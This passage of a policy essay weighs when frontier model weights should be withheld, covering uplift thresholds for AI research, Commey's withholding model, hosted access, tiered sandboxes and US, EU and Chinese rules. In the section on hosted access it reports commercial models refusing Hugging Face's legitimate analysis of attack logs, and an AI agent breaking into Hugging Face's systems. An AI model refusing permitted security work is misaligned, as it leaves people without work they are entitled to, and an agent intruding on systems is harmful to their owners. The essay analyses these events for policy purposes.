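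The strongest reply is that open weights don't spread power very far, because most people lack the chips to build on them. A release would mainly help second-tier companies and rich states. That could still prevent one company from dominating, but it would do little for universities, small firms or the public. A release would also help authoritarian governments with enough chips, which is the outcome Amodei fears most.

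This objection and the upstream argument both depend on whether outsiders have enough chips to build strong models. A release spreads both power and danger if they do, and little of either if they don't. It would be inconsistent to assume that outsiders can catch up when discussing competition but not when discussing risk, or the reverse.

There are other ways to share access besides releasing weights. Konwinski wants a publicly useful "research commons" with enough resources to compete, not "openness at all costs". This would help with the shortage of chips, which open weights don't address. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. A company could meet this condition by hosting the model, without publishing its weights.

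*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the argument that if a company can't safely let the public use a model, it shouldn't use the model to build a more powerful one, because building a more powerful model is riskier than allowing public use. These risks are separate while the company hosts the model, but an open release involves both, because anyone with enough chips can use the published weights to build a successor.

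Patel's proposal therefore addresses much of the objection about concentration without an open release. The companies would still set prices and conditions and choose their customers, and a government would have to enforce the proposal. If no government does, concentration remains a serious objection to withholding the weights.

### Gains for defenders

A release gives the model to defenders as well as attackers. A letter co-signed by Microsoft argues that defenders need abilities comparable to those of attackers so they can detect and simulate attacks, and that more people examining a model will find more of its weaknesses. This argument is strong in cybersecurity. Google recommends no more than level 2+ security for its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from stolen weights.

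In reply, Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while defence would take years of manufacturing and distribution even in the best case. He gives the American Covid vaccine programme as an example. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* makes the related point that people can keep improving their infrastructure, but human bodies will stay roughly as vulnerable as they are now. Amodei doesn't claim to know that attackers will gain more than defenders in every field, and wants tests to settle the question before release.

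For AI research, the balance depends on what defenders do with the model. They could use it to build better tools for finding software flaws, detecting outbreaks or monitoring other AI systems. But research agents do best when they can measure success quickly, and training speed is easier to measure than safety. The model may therefore speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

Defenders also have to deploy what they build. A patch protects the computer it is installed on, but a new method for making models safer doesn't protect anyone from a developer who chooses not to use it. If the main danger of releasing a research-capable model is that one careless group will use it to build a powerful system, thousands of careful users help only if their research also produces ways to detect or contain systems that other people build.

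## Turning the threshold into a release rule

A rule against publishing any model that "substantially speeds up AI research" is too vague, because two honest developers could test the same model and reach opposite decisions. A usable rule must specify what to measure, whose research the model would speed up, which model to compare it with, how much margin to leave for later improvements, and who decides.

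### What the rule has to fix

The thresholds at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly describe those companies' own research, but a release rule has to be based on how much research other people could do with the model. The most direct measure is the progress that teams make with the model in a fixed period, as in the trial proposed earlier. Benchmarks cost much less than a trial, so a developer could use them to decide which models need one.

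The result depends on how many chips the teams have. Commey notes that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a team with eight might find the model nearly useless. The rule should therefore specify a reference actor and its computing power. An organisation with many chips and few researchers is a sensible choice, since it gains the most from extra research labour.

The margin has to cover improvements that other people make to the model after its release. Greenblatt's limit, a 1.5-fold speedup in algorithmic progress, corresponds to a research uplift of about 2.1 in his model. Better tools raised GLM-5.2's score on PostTrainBench by 23%. If they raised uplift by the same proportion, a developer could release only models with a measured uplift below about 1.7. The margin needed could be much larger, because downloaders can also fine-tune the model and buy more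 chips. A rule should state how many years of such improvements it allows for.

Developers are poorly placed to make the decision alone. Commey notes that a company selling access to a model earns money by withholding the weights, whether or not this protects anyone. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard has an incentive to release them. If it publishes too much, other people bear most of the harm. An outside body would have its own biases, but it wouldn't profit directly from either choice. Governments haven't clearly taken on this role. Zhang observes that British and American agencies have recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards, yet no clear procedure exists for using it.

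### How small steps cross a line

The usual test is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. The test is hard to object to in a single case, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls this standard "a moving target" and adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

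Suppose public models currently give an uplift of 1.6, as estimated earlier, and developers may publish any model at most 10% better than the best public one. If someone releases a model 10% better every two months, the third release crosses 2.1. The table compares this rule with two others, using the same invented pace of releases.

| Rule | Highest public uplift after one year | After two years |
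|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the best public model | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| At most 20% above the best public model at the start of each year | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Never above 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

A fixed limit on the capability of released models stops the rise, while a yearly cap on added capability only slows it. The cap gives people time to prepare, but models released under it will eventually pass any given limit.

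Small steps are also nearly impossible to measure. Under the formula and assumptions in the section on randomized trials, detecting an uplift of 1.1 would take about 440 teams per group and cost roughly $36 million. A trial of ordinary size would usually find no clear difference, so each release would pass. Three such steps together produce an uplift of 1.33, which can be detected with about 49 teams per group. This is a strong reason to compare every candidate with the same old model instead of its immediate predecessor. An open-weight model works well as this reference model because anyone can keep an identical copy for years. For example, if GLM-5.2 gives an uplift of 1.6, a threshold of 2.1 would allow teams using the candidate to make at most about 1.3 times as much progress as teams using GLM-5.2.

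A hosted model that customers can already rent is a poor baseline for deciding whether to publish the weights of an equally capable one, because publication is permanent and a company or government can withdraw hosted access. That access can end suddenly, as it did when a US order cut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

Once another developer publishes a model above the fixed line, everyone who still obeys the rule gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. One solution is an exception that lets developers match the best public model but not exceed it. This doesn't raise the public level, provided that developers measure accurately. If each of them is allowed to be wrong by 5% in its own favour, successive releases can still raise the level in small steps, so a developer should have to show that even the top of its model's confidence interval is no higher than the existing model's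 level.

### Commey's model of withholding

A line determines which models to withhold, but withholding helps only against people whom it delays. Commey's 2026 model, mentioned earlier for its account of defenders, treats this as a race between groups looking for a substitute. A group that finds substitutes at a constant rate λ has one by time t with probability:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

The baseline rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the many small defenders, so their average waits (1/λ) are 1.05 and 1.43 years, as given earlier. Withholding the model therefore delays these defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it also keeps the model from opportunistic attackers who would never find a substitute.

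Commey compares four policies, weighing the benefits of access against misuse and the downside of an irreversible release. Commey also tests 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs to see how much the ranking of the policies depends on the assumptions.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe misuse, attackers slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
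| Selected defenders first, public release later | High misuse, but wide access valuable for defence | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse, attackers quick to find substitutes, many effective defenders | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

Safeguards can be worth including because they deter some casual misuse, even though skilled users remove them. At the baseline values, the best option is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years early, which is slightly better than releasing it immediately with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as advice, since it is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allows.

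The percentages depend on the input ranges Commey chooses, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges, but in only 7.7% with narrower ones. The model treats each group's search as independent and its rate as constant, so it leaves out the possibility that a leak supplies every group at once or that one group learns from what another has acquired. It also treats access as all or nothing, although a partly adequate substitute might be enough for some attacks.

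### When the withheld ability is research

The assumption of a constant rate is a better fit for a model that helps find software flaws than for one that can do AI research. Acquiring a research-capable model makes it easier to acquire the next model, so a delay in acquiring the first also delays the second.

As a simple extension, suppose an attacker with plenty of chips finds a research-capable model at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, and builds a dangerous successor at invented rates of 0.1 a year without that model and 0.3 a year with it. If a developer publishes the research-capable model today, the attacker has a 59% chance of having the successor within three years, compared with 50% if the developer withholds it.

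After three years, the attacker would have a 94% chance of having found a substitute for the withheld model anyway, so Commey's calculation, applied to the research-capable model alone, would show a difference of only six percentage points. The difference for the successor is still about ten points. Reviewers who ask only how soon people will get an equivalent model therefore underestimate how long a release's effects last.

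Defenders who have chips benefit in the same way. With a rate of 0.70 for the first step and the same rates for the second, a release raises a defender's chance of building a stronger model within three years from 47% to 59%, a larger gain than the attacker's. But most defenders in Commey's model are small organisations and volunteers who maintain software. They could use a released model to repair their own code, but few could build a successor. The finding that withholding mainly hurts defenders is therefore less convincing for AI research than for cybersecurity.

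### Hosted access, delays and tiers

A developer whose model is above the threshold can still let people use it through hosted access. The developer can then limit how many agents a customer runs and look for signs of an automated research loop, but hosting helps only if the developer does these things.

Hosted safeguards can also block legitimate work. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models. According to Commey, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face finished the work with its own copy of GLM-5.2. Researchers who study how AI systems might sabotage their developers could face similar refusals. Commey's suggested remedies include an emergency mode for identified users, with detailed records and a later review, and private copies of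 a model given to approved organisations in advance.

An early period for selected defenders works only if they finish their defences in time. If they deploy them at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and public release follows after a time T, the chance that a defender finishes before either is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, which means a patch takes about five months on average. At that rate, a three-month period succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year period 70%. No period, however long, would succeed more than 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute before the patch is ready. Defences against the products of AI research would probably take longer than software patches. If they took two years on average, a one-year period would succeed only 26% of the time.

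Delaying the release for everyone has the different advantage of producing better evidence. The developer can host the model for six months, see what customers build with it and measure its effect on the company's own research before deciding whether to release the weights. Past delays have varied widely. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it in 2019, while Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights after eleven days, which is too short for even one of the two-week trials described earlier.

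*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely available, including most of those already published. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment for using the model without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might not fit any safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

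For a research-capable model, the sandbox looks much safer than the restricted download. If 200 researchers each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%, and after one leak the model is effectively public. A good sandbox would still let safety researchers do much of the work they need weights for, provided that someone other than the developer chooses who gets access. The developer would have to supply some chips and staff.

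### Laws and government frameworks in December 2026

No law or official framework described here sets a level of AI research ability above which a developer must keep its weights private.

The European Union's rules come closest to a release threshold based on AI research automation. The AI Act is binding, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it. Özcan and colleagues report that, under the code, developers of both open and closed models should take core safety measures before release. Because open models are so hard to monitor after release, the code gives more weight in their case to pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can contribute to a systemic risk. But the four risks it singles out for assessment are chemical, biological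 and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a developer could examine research ability only as a route to one of those. Developers also set their own levels of acceptable risk under the code.

California requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three serious bills before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, directly addresses recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain human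 oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

Such limits suit a company that inspectors can visit, but they would be very hard to enforce against someone running a research loop on downloaded weights. For open models, the useful power is therefore the power to block a release. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models lag closed ones by a year or less, anything that closed models could do in December 2026 would probably be downloadable before those measures started.

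The White House has a voluntary review that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before its release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open-weight models from American companies. 高 (2026), in Yicai's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, cites two people at the White House's August meeting with AI companies who said the government would not test open-weight models for the time being. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that the White House has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check these accounts. Even if the review included open models, it wouldn't set a threshold for research automation,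 because it selects models by their cyber abilities.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. By 31 December each must form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, with minimum internal standards to follow by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* expects that companies left to themselves will measure whether AI can develop itself, along with dangerous capabilities and control. It also says the task force behind the accord has to solve the problem of open-weight safety. The accord could therefore lead to a shared test of research ability, which a release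 rule would need.

The developers of the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and have not signed the accord. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies that serve the public to handle content, privacy and security assessments, but Commey notes that their stated scope excludes research and internal uses. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. The government also promotes open-source AI abroad. A Chinese developer can adopt a research threshold voluntarily, but these rules do not require one.

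### A rule that only some developers follow

If a developer withholds a model, the public has to wait until someone who doesn't follow the rule publishes an equally capable one. The rule's effect therefore depends on how far ahead the developers who follow it are of the best developer who doesn't.

The lags given earlier were 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. If all American developers followed the rule and Chinese developers ignored it, the rule would make no difference to the best downloadable model unless an American company would otherwise have published a model stronger than Kimi. If a leading company would have published the weights of its best released model, the rule would prevent a jump of about three months, or more if the company has a better unreleased model.

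If Chinese developers followed the rule and Amazon didn't, people would wait at most about 84 days longer for a given level of ability, assuming Amazon kept its current pace without new Chinese models to learn from. At Commey's baseline rate, 44% of defenders who received the withheld model immediately could deploy their defences in that time. That would be a real benefit for cybersecurity, but 84 days is very little time to prepare for models that outsiders might spend years building.

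Partial compliance can also leave the public with less carefully tested models. The developers most willing to follow a rule are probably those that already test their models thoroughly. If they stopped releasing weights, users would turn to models that refuse very little, such as GLM-5.2. This would make little difference to skilled attackers, who can remove refusals, but it might matter to casual ones.

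A developer can more easily adopt the rule alone if it includes the matching exception, because the developer never has to stay behind the best public model and loses only the advantage of being first. The rule mainly burdens whoever leads in open weights, currently a few Chinese companies. They may have little reason to accept it while open release wins them users abroad. Özcan and colleagues mention doubts about whether Beijing will keep approving of open release if it comes to see the best models as strategic assets. China might then restrict releases to protect its own lead, which would limit what outsiders can download just as the rule would.
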